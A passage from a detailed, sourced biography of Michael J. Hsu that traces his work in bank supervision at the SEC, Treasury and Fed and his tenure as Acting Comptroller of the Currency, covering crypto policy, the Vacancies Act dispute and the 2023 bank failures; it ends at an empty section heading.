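# Michael J. Hsu: career from bank supervisor to Acting Comptroller of the Currency

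## Supervising investment banks and global banks, 2002–2021

Michael J. Hsu is an American bank supervisor who ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) from May 10, 2021 to February 10, 2025. The OCC is the US Treasury bureau that charters, regulates and supervises national banks. It supervises nearly 1,100 institutions, from community banks to the largest international ones, according to its official biography of him, *Michael J. Hsu*. These institutions account for roughly 70 percent of the country's banking activity, according to *Hon. Michael J. Hsu*, a HOPE Global Forums speaker biography from his time in office. Hsu served as Acting Comptroller, without a presidential nomination or a Senate vote. He had spent most of the nineteen years before that on the staff of other public bodies, supervising very large financial firms.

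Bank regulation sets public rules for all banks of a given kind, while bank supervision is the continuing, mostly confidential work of examining individual banks and pressing them to fix the problems examiners find. In *Evolving Bank Supervision*, a speech to European supervisors in Frankfurt, Hsu (2024) compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. A driver can stay under the limit and still drive badly. Hsu saw a similar problem in finance early in his career, at an agency supervising a firm that met its capital and liquidity requirements until the week it collapsed.

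Hsu has a bachelor's degree from Brown University, a master's in finance from George Washington University and a law degree from New York University. In 2002 he became a staff attorney in the Legal Division of the Federal Reserve Board, the governing body of the US central bank. Two years later he moved to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the securities markets, as a financial economist. Information about these early posts comes from biographical notes written for official or conference use. *Michael J. Hsu* (2025), a speaker page from the Center for Assurance Research and Engineering at George Mason University, gives the fullest set of dates.

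### The SEC's voluntary program

Five independent investment banks dominated Wall Street in 2004: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC regulated their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that buy and sell securities, but it had no statutory power over the parent companies. Erik Sirri, who directed the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets from 2006 to 2009, said in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2021) that a firm like Lehman might have a thousand subsidiaries and that the SEC could look into only a small part of the group. The agency had learned from the earlier failure of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert that losses elsewhere in a group can destroy a sound broker-dealer, because traders stop dealing with it as soon as they doubt the parent.

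The pressure for change came from a European Union directive that required financial groups operating there to have a supervisor for the whole group. Groups without one faced extra capital charges or the expense of a separate European holding company. The Federal Reserve was the natural candidate in the United States, and any of the five investment banks could have come under its supervision by buying a small bank, but Sirri said they did not want the Fed as their supervisor.

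So the SEC offered to supervise the firms itself. Its only leverage was its authority to set how much capital a broker-dealer must hold. A firm that let the SEC supervise its entire group could compute its broker-dealer's capital with mathematical models instead of the fixed deductions that the older rule prescribed for each type of security. The SEC adopted this arrangement in 2004 as the Consolidated Supervised Entity (CSE) program. Sirri (2008), in *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in the Credit Markets*, told a Senate subcommittee that all five firms volunteered in 2004 and 2005, and called the arrangement "a significant regulatory extrapolation".

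Sirri (2008) also explained that spring, in *Testimony Concerning Oversight of Risk Management at Investment Banks*, that each investment bank's parent company had to document its risk controls, open them to SEC staff and calculate group capital every month under the Basel standards, the international rules for bank capital. Capital had to equal at least 10 percent of assets weighted by risk. Each parent also had to keep a pool of cash and easily sold securities because investment banks, unlike commercial banks, could not at that time borrow from the Fed in an emergency.

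Each firm had to size the pool so that its parent company could pay everything that fell due during twelve months in which nobody would lend to the firm without collateral. The firms also assumed that regulators at home and abroad would not release any money held in regulated subsidiaries. In 2006 this meant a minimum of $10 billion for each firm except Bear Stearns, the smallest, which had to hold $5 billion.

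The SEC ran the program with only 25 staff in June 2008. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC Office of Inspector General, reported about 13 monitors, who worked in teams of three on each firm and relied mainly on periodic meetings and the firms' own filings. Seven inspectors did the formal examinations. Fed examiners, by contrast, "kind of live at the bank", as Sirri later put it.

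Hsu was on this staff from 2004 to 2008. The Center for Assurance Research and Engineering says he "prudentially supervised" the large investment banks, and he confirmed this in one sentence of his Frankfurt speech. Neither source identifies the firms he covered or anything he recommended. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), the court-appointed examiner's report on Lehman's bankruptcy, lists three interviewees from the CSE program, and Hsu is not among them. These records don't support praise or blame for him personally.

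### The run on Bear Stearns

The liquidity pool was sized to cover the loss of unsecured loans and made no allowance for losing secured ones. Investment banks financed much of their stock of securities through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a firm gives a lender a bond in exchange for cash and promises to buy the bond back, often the next day. Because the lender holds the bond, the SEC assumed that such loans would stay available in a crisis, though perhaps on worse terms. But if a firm finances $50 billion of bonds this way and its lenders decline to renew, it needs $50 billion the following morning, however good the bonds are.

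Bear Stearns held many mortgage securities, and its total assets were about 33 times its equity. In June 2007, two hedge funds it managed collapsed because of subprime mortgage losses, and SEC staff then began checking the firm's capital and liquidity every day. Its liquidity pool grew from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008, more than four times the required amount.

In the week of March 10, 2008, some of Bear Stearns's derivatives counterparties asked other dealers to take over their contracts with the firm, and hedge funds moved their cash elsewhere. Erik Sirri of the SEC told senators that these first departures seemed to have prompted others. Lenders then refused to make repo loans to Bear, even against high-quality bonds worth more than the loans. On March 14 the New York Fed lent Bear money through JPMorgan Chase, and two days later JPMorgan agreed to buy the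 firm.

A year later Sirri concluded, in testimony quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC What Wasn't Working and Why* (2009), that "no parent company liquidity pool can withstand a 'run on the bank.'" This is a fair description of the pools as the SEC had designed them, but it is less persuasive as an excuse. Bear Stearns had started work in November 2006 on a 60-day cash forecast that did not take secured lending for granted, and it had tried to arrange committed loans in advance. The Inspector General inferred that the firm had seen this danger more than a year before it failed. Its preparations did not save it, but the SEC's standard still assumed that secured lending would remain available. The agency added shorter and harsher scenarios, in which secured funding becomes unavailable, only after the collapse.

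Lehman's reported liquidity pool was misleading. According to Courthouse News, Valukas told a congressional hearing that the firm claimed $41 billion of liquidity the weekend before its bankruptcy without disclosing that it had already tied up more than $15 billion of those assets elsewhere.

The Inspector General published the audit of the CSE program on September 25, 2008, at the request of Senator Charles Grassley. Its central finding was that Bear Stearns, by its own data, had met the capital and liquidity requirements throughout. SEC staff had noticed most of the firm's problems, including its concentration in mortgages and heavy borrowing. They also knew that its risk managers were short of staff, reviewed mortgage models late and sat close enough to the traders to raise doubts about their independence, but they did not make the firm change course. The program set no limit on leverage,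 and the Commission had admitted four of the five firms before its inspectors finished their work.

The auditors concluded that the program "failed to carry out its mission". Their audit did not cover whether weak oversight caused the collapse. SEC managers accepted 21 of the auditors' 26 recommendations.

Two disputes remain about what the episode proves, one of which concerns capital. SEC leaders said Bear Stearns was solvent but had lost the market's confidence, while Lee Pickard, a former director of the same SEC division, blamed too little capital and too few constraints on debt. The Inspector General partly agreed with Pickard. Lenders had been pushing Bear Stearns away from unsecured loans for months, and the auditors took this as a sign that the market thought the firm had too little capital, whatever the official ratio showed. That seems right, and it makes a liquidity problem rather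 hard to distinguish from a capital problem.

The other dispute is about how much power the SEC had. In 2021 Sirri maintained that the SEC "couldn't have stopped them from taking holding company leverage". But in June 2008 Sirri had told the Senate that the SEC could effectively require a parent to hold more capital, enlarge its liquidity pool or change its risk management, and that it had done each of these at various firms in the previous two years. The earlier account fits better with the audit and with the view of Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC after the crisis and conceded that "we could have pushed the limits of our authority of this program more". Schapiro nevertheless called the program "flawed in its design", with some justification. The SEC's last resort was to stop supervising a group, but this would have endangered the firm's business in Europe, so it was hard to threaten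 over the size of a mortgage book.

The SEC closed the program because no firms were left in it. On September 15, 2008, Lehman announced its bankruptcy and Bank of America announced that it would buy Merrill Lynch. Six days later, the Fed approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies. The two firms felt compelled to convert, which gave them access to emergency loans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bear Stearns’ former CEO defends practices* (2010). The change also put them under the Fed's supervision, which all five firms had avoided in 2004.

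Hsu has said little in public about these years. He brought them up in Frankfurt when he said that supervisors expect criticism after a public failure, grow defensive and retreat into checklists, and that he had "experienced this personally". In American Banker's *Q&A*, an interview from the end of his term, he recalled that the market mood when he took office in 2021 reminded him of the time before 2008.

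### The Treasury and the IMF

Hsu moved from the SEC to the Treasury Department, again as a financial economist, soon after Congress approved the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) in October 2008. TARP was a fund of up to $700 billion for rescuing the financial system. The Treasury had to set up a new office to run it, with "no playbook to follow", according to the Service to America Medals, an award program that later honored the TARP team. The program's special inspector general told the Senate Finance Committee that by March 31, 2009, the government had spent more than $300 billion of the fund (Barofsky, 2009).

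One recipient was American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets at the end of 2007. The Congressional Research Service (2013) traced its extraordinary losses largely to a subsidiary that dealt in financial derivatives, AIG Financial Products, and to a separate program that lent out securities belonging to AIG's insurance companies. State regulators supervised the insurers, while the Office of Thrift Supervision, a small federal agency, was mainly responsible for the derivatives business. The agency had also been the nominal group supervisor of some of the investment banks, and Sirri complained that it never examined holding companies as closely as the Fed did. The Fed at first supported AIG itself because it judged that a disorderly failure could make fragile markets worse. TARP money later supplemented and eventually replaced the Fed's support.

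Hsu's role is known only from biographies, which say he "helped stand up" TARP and "oversaw AIG". The second phrase may overstate his authority, since he was a financial economist. At the congressional *Hearing on TARP and Other Government Assistance for AIG* (2010), the Treasury's witness was Jim Millstein, its chief restructuring officer. Hsu may well have monitored AIG day to day, but people far above him made the decisions about its rescue.

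He then worked as a Financial Sector Expert at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and reviews their financial systems. The speaker page at George Mason describes the work as assessing risks to financial stability. He stayed only briefly and was back at the Federal Reserve by 2010.

### The Fed's program for the largest banks

This time he joined the Board's Division of Supervision and Regulation, where he stayed for eleven years. His first task, he told American Banker, was "helping to stand up" the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC), a new program for the biggest firms. It covered the global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) operating in the United States, whose failure could damage the world financial system.

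Hsu explained the reasoning behind such a program most clearly in the Frankfurt speech. Bank supervisors had traditionally given each bank its own team under an examiner-in-charge. Hsu said the crisis showed that one team would never be enough for a G-SIB, "no matter how well resourced or empowered", because the bank was too large, too complicated and spread over too many countries. Supervisors therefore gave more weight to horizontal teams, in which specialists in one subject, such as liquidity or cyber risk, examine it across a group of banks and compare the results. A bank's plan for surviving a run may look sensible to people who see only that bank, but comparing it with competitors' plans may reveal an assumption that no other bank would make.

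Hsu acknowledged that horizontal teams were not new. Before the crisis deepened, SEC staff had run similar cross-firm reviews of leveraged lending, securitization, hedge fund derivatives and private equity, and told each investment bank how it compared with its peers. These comparisons evidently did not make the firms safe on their own. By Hsu's account, the people making the comparisons gained enough influence after 2008 to balance the teams assigned to each bank. Several teams may reach different views of the same bank, and he considered getting a consistent judgment from them one of the main duties of an agency's leaders.

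By the end of his time at the Fed, Hsu was an associate director and chaired the Operating Committee of the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC). According to the OCC, the Operating Committee was responsible for supervising the global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) operating in the United States. His George Mason biography makes the stronger claim that he "led the supervision program". Both descriptions come from summaries written to introduce him, and neither they nor his interview connects him with a decision about a particular bank. According to HOPE Global Forums, he also co-chaired the Fed's Systemic Risk Integration Forum and sat on a risk group of the Basel Committee, which sets international bank capital standards.

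He was more specific about living wills. Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires the largest banking groups to write these plans, which explain how a group could go through bankruptcy quickly without spreading the damage. The Fed reviews them jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The plans return to a question from the CSE program about where a group holds its cash and whether that cash would be allowed to move when the parent needs it. Hsu came to deal directly with Janet Yellen, then chair of the Fed, chiefly through this work. As Treasury Secretary in 2021, she chose him for the OCC.

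The Frankfurt speech also gives a longer history of why supervision had to change. Thirty years earlier, only five American banks had more than $100 billion in assets, and together they held $800 billion. By 2024 there were 32, and they held over $17 trillion. From around 2012, cyberattacks, market-rigging scandals and failures to stop money laundering added to the older worry about bad loans, and examiners trained to assess loans had to review computer systems too.

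As evidence that they could, Hsu cited July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airlines and other industries but left banks largely unaffected. He partly credited years of pressure from supervisors. The claim is plausible but hard to test, and it is complicated by a figure in a footnote to the same speech. That August, 33 percent of the large banks under the OCC had an adverse rating for their information technology. Either the pressure had produced resilience that the ratings did not yet reflect, or the banks had been somewhat lucky.

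Hsu was more willing to criticize his own profession. He told the conference that supervisors like procedure, and that a procedure meant to help them can end up constraining them. Because a checklist gives every item the same weight, an examiner may spend as long on a trivial defect as on a fatal one. He wanted examiners to concentrate on the largest risks and knowingly leave others alone. For that to work, agencies would have to treat a failure in a neglected area differently from one in a priority area, and shift responsibility for the choice from the team at the bank to the senior officials who set the priorities, a group that by then included Hsu.

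## Appointment and first priorities, 2021–2022

Hsu took over an agency that had gone almost a year without a Senate-confirmed head. Joseph Otting, whom President Trump had appointed as Comptroller, left on May 29, 2020. He had announced his departure a day after the OCC finalized new community lending rules on its own (ABA Banking Journal, *Otting Announces Departure from OCC; Brooks to Serve as Acting Comptroller*, 2020). His deputy Brian Brooks, a former chief legal officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ran the OCC until January 2021, and Blake Paulson, the agency's chief operating officer, then ran it until May. Hsu was the third acting head in a year (Kutler, *There’s an Opening at the Top of the OCC, but No Vacuum*, 2021).

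Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who knew Hsu from the Fed, announced on May 7, 2021 that she would make him First Deputy Comptroller. The appointment was enough to put him in charge because the First Deputy has the Comptroller's powers and duties while that post is vacant, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Secretary Yellen Announces Intention to Appoint Michael J. Hsu* (2021), which cites section 4 of title 12 of the U.S. Code. The president nominates a Comptroller and the Senate confirms one, but the Treasury Secretary alone appoints up to four deputies and designates one of them First Deputy.

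Hsu told American Banker in January 2025 that when he got the call, he asked whether he would be "just keeping the seat warm" or doing the job, and that he could have understood either. Yellen told him he had to do the job, and Hsu had no idea how long it would last.

In public, Hsu started more modestly. In a first-day message to staff, he promised to work on urgent problems "until the 32nd Comptroller is confirmed" (OCC, 2021). About three weeks later, an American Banker reporter asked him what an acting head should not do (*Interim OCC chief has full plate — but acknowledges limited authority*). Brooks had more or less answered "nothing" to the same question. Hsu disagreed, saying that pressing issues needed attention but the rest belonged to a confirmed Comptroller. He said "If it can wait, it should wait", but added that waiting is also a decision.

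Brooks was probably closer to being right about the law. Courts usually hold that an acting official has the same authority as the officer he stands in for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2025). Hsu's restraint was therefore a choice, and its limits were flexible because he decided which issues were pressing. He soon included bank risk-taking, inequality, financial technology and climate change. In July 2021 he also abolished the post of chief operating officer, which Otting had created, and took direct charge of the supervision units, changes that a caretaker would have been unlikely to make.

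### How long could he serve?

President Biden sent the Senate his nomination of Saule Omarova, a Cornell law professor, as Comptroller on November 2, 2021. She was popular with progressives, but Republicans attacked her ideas about bank regulation and her birthplace in the former Soviet Union, as KSAT's *Biden to withdraw embattled banking regulator nominee* (2021) reported. A few moderate Democrats reportedly refused to support her, which left her without enough votes in an evenly divided Senate, according to the Structured Finance Association (2021). Biden withdrew the nomination on December 7.

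The withdrawal gave Republicans a deadline. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits how long people may temporarily fill posts that require Senate confirmation. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, an acting officer may serve for 210 days after the vacancy begins, for as long as a nomination is pending, and for another 210 days if that nomination fails. Counted from December 7, 2021, the 210 days ended on July 5, 2022.

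In May 2022 Representative Patrick McHenry of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the House Financial Services Committee, and several colleagues wrote to Hsu that he would be ineligible to serve after that date. They warned that banks could then challenge his decisions in court, because the Vacancies Act strips legal force from the acts of an ineligible official. In the letter, which the newsletter bankregblog quoted in *Weekly Round Up*, they also complained about Hsu's actions against Jelena McWilliams, the Trump-appointed chair of the FDIC, whose board included Hsu. Hsu replied that the Vacancies Act did not apply to him because he served under section 4, according to American Banker's *Amid ‘whiplash’ at OCC, Hsu expects to serve for ‘foreseeable future’*.

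McHenry's side accepted that Yellen had used section 4 to appoint Hsu, but argued that because section 4 has no time limit, the limit in the Vacancies Act should apply. The Act's wording makes this argument difficult, because its 210-day limit covers a person serving "as described under section 3345", the Act's own list of eligible stand-ins. The Act also allows temporary service outside its own rules where another statute expressly designates an officer to do a vacant job "temporarily in an acting capacity". If Hsu held his powers under section 4 alone, the 210-day limit did not apply to him.

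Hsu's reading also has weaknesses. Section 4, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, doesn't contain the word "acting", so a critic can doubt that it "expressly" designates anybody to serve in an acting capacity. Section 4 is also missing from a Senate committee's 1998 list of about 40 statutes that it expected to survive the new law. Neither point seems enough to defeat his reading. Section 4 identifies the office, the deputies who step in and when they do so. The equivalent provision for the attorney general, which the committee did list, merely allows the deputy to "exercise all the duties of that office" during a vacancy. The committee's list also skips two numbers, so the committee may have left out section 4 by mistake.

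Other officials had mostly agreed with Hsu. Under Brooks, the OCC had adopted the same interpretation when a commenter questioned his authority to issue a rule. In February 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Vacancies Act's time limits did not apply to an acting head of Social Security who served under that agency's own statute. A federal appeals court ruled similarly that year in a case about the housing finance regulator. But a trial judge had suggested in 2020 that the Act's penalty might apply to such officials, and Justice Department lawyers have held since 1977 that a president must nominate somebody within a reasonable time.

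Hsu had the stronger argument about the texts. The reasonable-time standard was more of a problem for the White House, which had suggested no new candidate by the middle of 2022. In an email to staff that May, Hsu said he hoped and expected to stay for the foreseeable future. He also repeated words employees had used to describe their changes of leadership, including "whiplash" and "see-saw". He served for 45 months, the longest acting term in the agency's history.

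Republicans also had a political objection, which winning the legal argument did not resolve. In August 2024 members of the House Financial Services Committee (2024) complained that the FDIC's board was passing contested measures by three votes to two only because Hsu supported them. The Senate had never had the chance to confirm or reject him.

### Four priorities

Nine days into the job, Hsu gave the House Financial Services Committee a list of four problems he considered urgent (*Statement of Michael J. Hsu*, 2021).

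Hsu's first concern was complacency among banks. They had come through the pandemic in good health, and their average return on equity in the last quarter of 2020 was 11 percent, slightly higher than a year earlier. But although business lending had grown by 3.1 percent in 2020, it would have shrunk by 9.1 percent without the government's emergency loan program for small firms. Banks that are short of good loans may take bad risks to keep up their earnings. As a warning, Hsu cited Archegos, a private investment firm whose collapse that spring had led to $10 billion of losses.

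He was also watching for what he called capitulation, in which banks set aside their own objections to an activity because they feared losing clients. A year earlier, most large financial firms had avoided crypto and limited their dealings with special purpose acquisition companies, shell companies that raise money to buy another business. By May 2021, some banks had built the controls they needed for this work, while others had capitulated. Both groups might be within the rules, so Hsu considered telling them apart a job for supervision rather than regulation.

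On inequality, he cited research showing that homes in neighborhoods that are half Black were worth roughly half as much as those in neighborhoods with no Black residents. A Fed survey had found that the gap in financial well-being between white adults and Black and Hispanic adults had widened by four percentage points since 2017. He said banks had historically treated many poor people "as either credits to be avoided or credits to be exploited".

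Hsu could address only part of the problem he described, because house prices and household finances depend on much besides banks. He could enforce fair lending law, and later that year the OCC fined Trustmark National Bank $4 million for violating the Fair Housing Act. He could also bring banks together through Project REACh, which the OCC had launched under Brooks. The project encouraged banks to use records of rent and utility payments to assess some of the 45 million Americans who have no credit score. Twenty-two banks had pledged help to minority-owned banks, including nearly half a billion dollars of investment.

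The third problem was digitalization, which gave Hsu "déjà vu". In the 1990s and 2000s, securities firms used new financial products to take lending business from banks. Credit became cheaper to allocate, but a large and lightly regulated "shadow banking" system grew and then collapsed in 2008. Now technology companies were using tools such as machine learning and the distributed ledgers behind cryptocurrencies to take over payments.

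Hsu used the comparison mainly to make a point about regulators, and it works better for that than as a claim that payment apps are as dangerous as the mortgage securities of 2007. Each agency had dealt with its own piece of the older system, and he thought they were repeating the mistake because they had no shared answer to where the boundary of regulated banking should lie. The SEC's voluntary program for investment banks, where he had worked, resulted from such a gap. He saw no easy solution in bank charters either. Granting one might give a technology company the benefits of being a bank without the responsibilities, while refusing might push it into a new shadow system.

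Hsu also made climate change a priority, but only as it affected the safety of banks. Banks face physical risks, such as storm damage to the property behind their loans, and transition risks, such as losses when governments restrict carbon emissions. He admitted that methods for measuring these risks were still immature. By August the OCC had joined an international network of central banks and supervisors working on climate risk and appointed Darrin Benhart as its climate change risk officer.

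Three of these priorities remained under much the same names when Hsu testified in May 2024, according to Compliance Cohort's *Hsu Testifies Before Congress and Highlights OCC’s Priorities*. The fourth, reducing inequality, had become promoting fairness.

### Reviewing the previous administration's rules

Hsu also ordered a review of what he had inherited, including the 2020 community lending rule, Brooks's guidance on crypto and pending applications for charters. He paused approvals of novel charters during the review, as he told senators that August (Hsu, 2021, *Oral Statement of Michael J. Hsu*). By then Congress had repealed a different OCC rule, which determined which company counts as the "true lender" when a bank and a technology firm make loans together. Hsu asked staff to collect data on such partnerships so the OCC could distinguish useful ones from "rent-a-charter" arrangements,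 in which a nonbank lender uses a bank's legal privileges.

He left the Fair Access rule out of the review. Brooks had finalized it on his last day in office, and the OCC withdrew it before publication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency’s Fair Access to Financial Services* (2021). The rule would have let the largest banks refuse a customer only on the basis of measured, individual risk, not because they or their critics disliked the customer's industry. The OCC's *Fair Access to Financial Services* (2021) records that about 31,290 of the roughly 35,700 public comments on the proposal opposed it, though some 28,000 of the total were form letters from a single organization. Asked why he would not revive the rule, Hsu told American Banker that it did not fit his priorities. That was a thin answer, given that several Republican members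 of Congress had written to the OCC about the issue in 2020.

### Crypto

Under Brooks, the OCC had told national banks that they could hold cryptocurrency for customers, keep the cash reserves behind stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value) and run computers that help verify transactions. According to Treasury & Risk's *Are Crypto and DeFi Threats to the Global Financial System?* (2021), the agency had been "the great hope of the cryptocurrency world".

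Hsu took a different line in September 2021, when he addressed the industry's own trade group, the Blockchain Association. In *Cryptocurrencies, Decentralized Finance, and Key Lessons from the 2008 Financial Crisis*, Hsu (2021) argued that innovation for its own sake risked producing "a mountain of fool's gold". He compared crypto with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, in the early 2000s, noting that clever people had engineered both. He thought that most innovation in crypto served trading and seldom solved a problem in the real economy. He also told his audience that they could still change direction.

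The OCC's new policy followed in November. Brooks's permissions stayed legally valid, but a bank now had to notify its supervisory office, show that it had adequate controls and wait for a written "non-objection" before starting. Hsu explained in an OCC news release (2021) that many of these products "present novel risks". Banks already active in crypto could continue but were supposed to notify their supervisors, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *OCC Issues Interpretive Letter Regarding the Authority of Banks*.

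Hsu handled this as a supervisor would, making each bank's permission depend on examiners' judgment of that bank without writing a new rule or banning any activity. Earlier that autumn, he had argued that "rules are inert" while the behavior that destroys trust keeps changing. Because supervision is mostly confidential, however, outsiders cannot easily tell a series of well-founded objections from an unannounced ban. The crypto press noticed the ambiguity at once, and The Block titled its report *OCC affirms Brooks-era permissions for banks to handle crypto — sort of* (2021).

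Members of the House Financial Services Committee later made a broader objection to similar procedures at the FDIC and the Fed. They argued that rules should be neutral between technologies, and that extra hurdles for one technology, regardless of how a bank uses it, miss the real risks. Hsu had told American Banker in 2021 that his own belief in crypto was irrelevant and that his job was to see that banks handled it safely. His case is stronger for some activities than for others. A bank that loses the only key to a customer's bitcoin cannot correct the error in its books, but holding dollars for a stablecoin company looks much more like ordinary banking.

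Crypto markets lost about $2 trillion in 2022, and the exchange FTX was among many firms that went bankrupt. Hsu later said that "the banking system was fine" because the OCC had consistently focused on safety. The result is consistent with his policy, and his warnings came before the crash, but how much difference the warnings made is less clear. The non-objection requirement covered only banks under the OCC and had existed for less than a year when FTX failed, and some of those banks would have stayed away from crypto anyway.

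### Community lending, overdrafts and climate

The Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) of 1977 encourages banks to serve the poorer parts of the areas where they take deposits. The OCC, the Fed and the FDIC each apply it to the banks they supervise. In 2020 the OCC issued a new rule without the other two agencies, which left national banks with different rules from their competitors. Within days of taking office, Hsu suspended the data collection the rule required. In July 2021 he announced that the OCC would propose rescinding the rule and would work on a joint replacement. He argued that the pandemic had changed circumstances and that the OCC had learned lessons from putting part of the rule into practice. When American Banker asked what the lessons were, he said little more than that parts of the rule were complicated.

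The OCC restored the 1995 framework, and the three agencies issued a joint rule in October 2023. The rule responded to online banking by grading large banks on their lending where they made many loans but had no branches. Trade groups led by the American Bankers Association sued in a Texas federal court in February 2024, arguing that the Act covers only the communities around a bank's deposit-taking offices. In March, a judge blocked the rule while the case continued.

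In January 2025, Hsu said that regulators and banks normally pull policy back and forth in a fairly predictable way, like two bodies in orbit. Such lawsuits add the courts as a third body, he said, and nobody can predict the motion of three. He expected banks to tire of the uncertainty. That may be right over the long run, but in this case the plaintiffs wanted to keep the rules they already knew, and they had succeeded. Hsu had removed the 2020 rule, but its replacement was still in litigation when he left.

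He had more freedom with overdraft fees, which banks charge when a payment exceeds the money in an account. From late 2021 he urged banks to redesign their overdraft programs voluntarily, and in his May 2022 email he listed overdraft reform among the agency's accomplishments. In April 2023 the OCC warned banks that certain practices could be unfair or deceptive, such as charging a fee on a card purchase that the customer had enough money to cover when they made it.

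The OCC also set climate policy through guidance. It published draft principles in December 2021, and in October 2023 the three agencies agreed on a final version for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The agencies asked boards and managers to include climate in their ordinary risk management but did not limit lending to any industry. Two months later, Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2023) complained to Hsu of an "onslaught of proposals" that year, in which they included guidance and principles as well as rules. They said that significant proposals had little or no analysis behind them.

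In 2022, Hsu told his staff that safety, soundness and fairness "are not political issues". In his last weeks in office he qualified this, saying that politics can change a regulator's priorities and that this is healthy within limits. The qualification applies more to climate than to his other priorities. An examiner can use maps and past claims to estimate how a flood would affect a bank's mortgages, but estimating losses from future carbon policy requires guessing who will win elections.

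## Bank failures, large banks and AI, 2023 to January 2025

Silvergate Bank, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank collapsed between March and May 2023. Interest rates had risen fast over the previous year, which reduced the value of bonds and loans that banks had acquired when rates were low. Many depositors at these banks held far more than the FDIC insures, so they had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Signature had about $110 billion in assets when it closed on March 12, and First Republic had about $213 billion when it closed on May 1, according to BankRegReports' *Bank Failure*. All four had state charters, and their federal supervisor was either the Fed or the FDIC.

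Hsu took some credit for the fact that no OCC banks were on this list. In an interview for Bloomberg Law's *Hsu’s Tenure Policing Banks Guided by Examiner’s Eye, Risk Focus* (2025), he said that "hammering on risk management" had "helped keep OCC banks in a safer posture". Peter Dugas, a consultant who had worked at the Treasury under George W. Bush, praised Hsu's attention to fundamentals. Steven Kelly of Yale's Program on Financial Stability wondered whether closer supervision or luck had saved the OCC's banks. Kelly said that if the agency's leadership deserved the credit, this should be Hsu's legacy, and the other agencies should study how he had done it.

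### Supervision or luck

In November 2024, Hsu told House members that OCC-supervised banks "stood strong" through the crypto crash and the rise in interest rates, and added, "That was not luck" (Hsu, 2024, *Oral Statement Before the Committee on Financial Services*). One of those banks had failed the month before. In January 2025 he made a narrower claim to American Banker, that "none of the large bank failures were OCC banks", which is correct.

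Eight insured banks failed during his term. Bankrate's *List of failed banks* shows none in 2021 or 2022, five in 2023, two in 2024 and one in January 2025. Silvergate is not included because it closed voluntarily and repaid its depositors. The bank that failed in January 2025 was a state-chartered savings bank, according to Orrick's *FDIC releases audit of causes and response to January 2025 community bank* (2026). The only national bank among the eight was the First National Bank of Lindsay, Oklahoma, which had $107.8 million in assets, according to the FDIC's *Bank Failures* page.

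The Lindsay bank dated from 1902 and had one office. The OCC closed it on October 18, 2024, after finding false records and signs of fraud, according to an OCC (2024) news release. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Safety and Soundness* (2025) attributed the failure to a breakdown of internal controls, which had let one or more employees alter the books and hide bad loans from examiners. The FDIC expected to lose $42.3 million. Danny Seibel, the former chief executive, later pleaded guilty to bank fraud, and the OCC banned him from banking in June 2026, according to Traders Union's *OCC issues June enforcement actions, ends Bank of America order* (2026). One fraud at a tiny bank is little evidence of how the OCC handled interest rate risk, but internal controls are a large part of the risk management that Hsu had been pressing banks to improve.

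A researcher would need to compare banks with similar bonds and depositors but different supervisors to separate the effect of supervision from luck. The researcher would look at when examiners objected to the risks and whether the bank then reduced them before March 2023. Outsiders can't make that comparison in full because they don't have the examination records.

The Government Accountability Office's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the Fed and the FDIC had identified numerous problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action. For a broader study, the GAO examined concerns that the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC had raised from 2018 to 2022, along with examination documents from 60 institutions. Banking Dive reported that the study found the OCC generally followed its procedures for turning a concern into an enforcement action. These findings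 fit what Hsu had said in American Banker's *OCC's Hsu talks banking crisis, mergers and regulatory reforms* (2023), that examiners elsewhere had seen the risks and that the failure was in not acting on them.

The finding is weaker evidence for Hsu than for the OCC, because about two-thirds of the period came before he took office and he probably inherited much of the discipline the auditors found. The 60 institutions were also not a representative sample.

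Four collapses are too few to show whether OCC supervision made a difference. If half of the banks most exposed to a run had national charters and supervision had no effect, the chance that none of the four failed banks would be a national bank was about one in sixteen. But the collapses were not independent. Silvergate and Signature both took large deposits from crypto firms, and Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic both relied on wealthy customers in northern California. If the four collapses are counted as two events, the chance rises to about one in four. Hsu's caution about crypto may have kept national banks away from crypto firms' deposits, although Silvergate and Signature had built their crypto business before he became Acting Comptroller.

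New York Community Bank, which had come under the OCC through a merger in December 2022, nearly failed in early 2024. Its crisis began in January, and investors rescued it in March with about $1 billion. "Stood strong" is therefore too generous. Overall, the OCC seems to have been better at acting on its concerns than the other two agencies, but it was probably also lucky in which banks had chosen its charter.

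After Silicon Valley Bank failed, Hsu told American Banker, supervisors identified the banks most vulnerable to very fast runs and made them improve their liquidity. But he conceded that even when supervision is good, the public cannot see it or know whether supervisors are treating all banks alike and will keep doing so. He and Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, therefore wanted a public rule. It would also have dealt with banks' readiness to use the discount window, the Fed's emergency lending facility, which many banks avoid because borrowing there looks like a bailout. They started work on the rule but left it for their successors to finish.

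### Banks too big to manage

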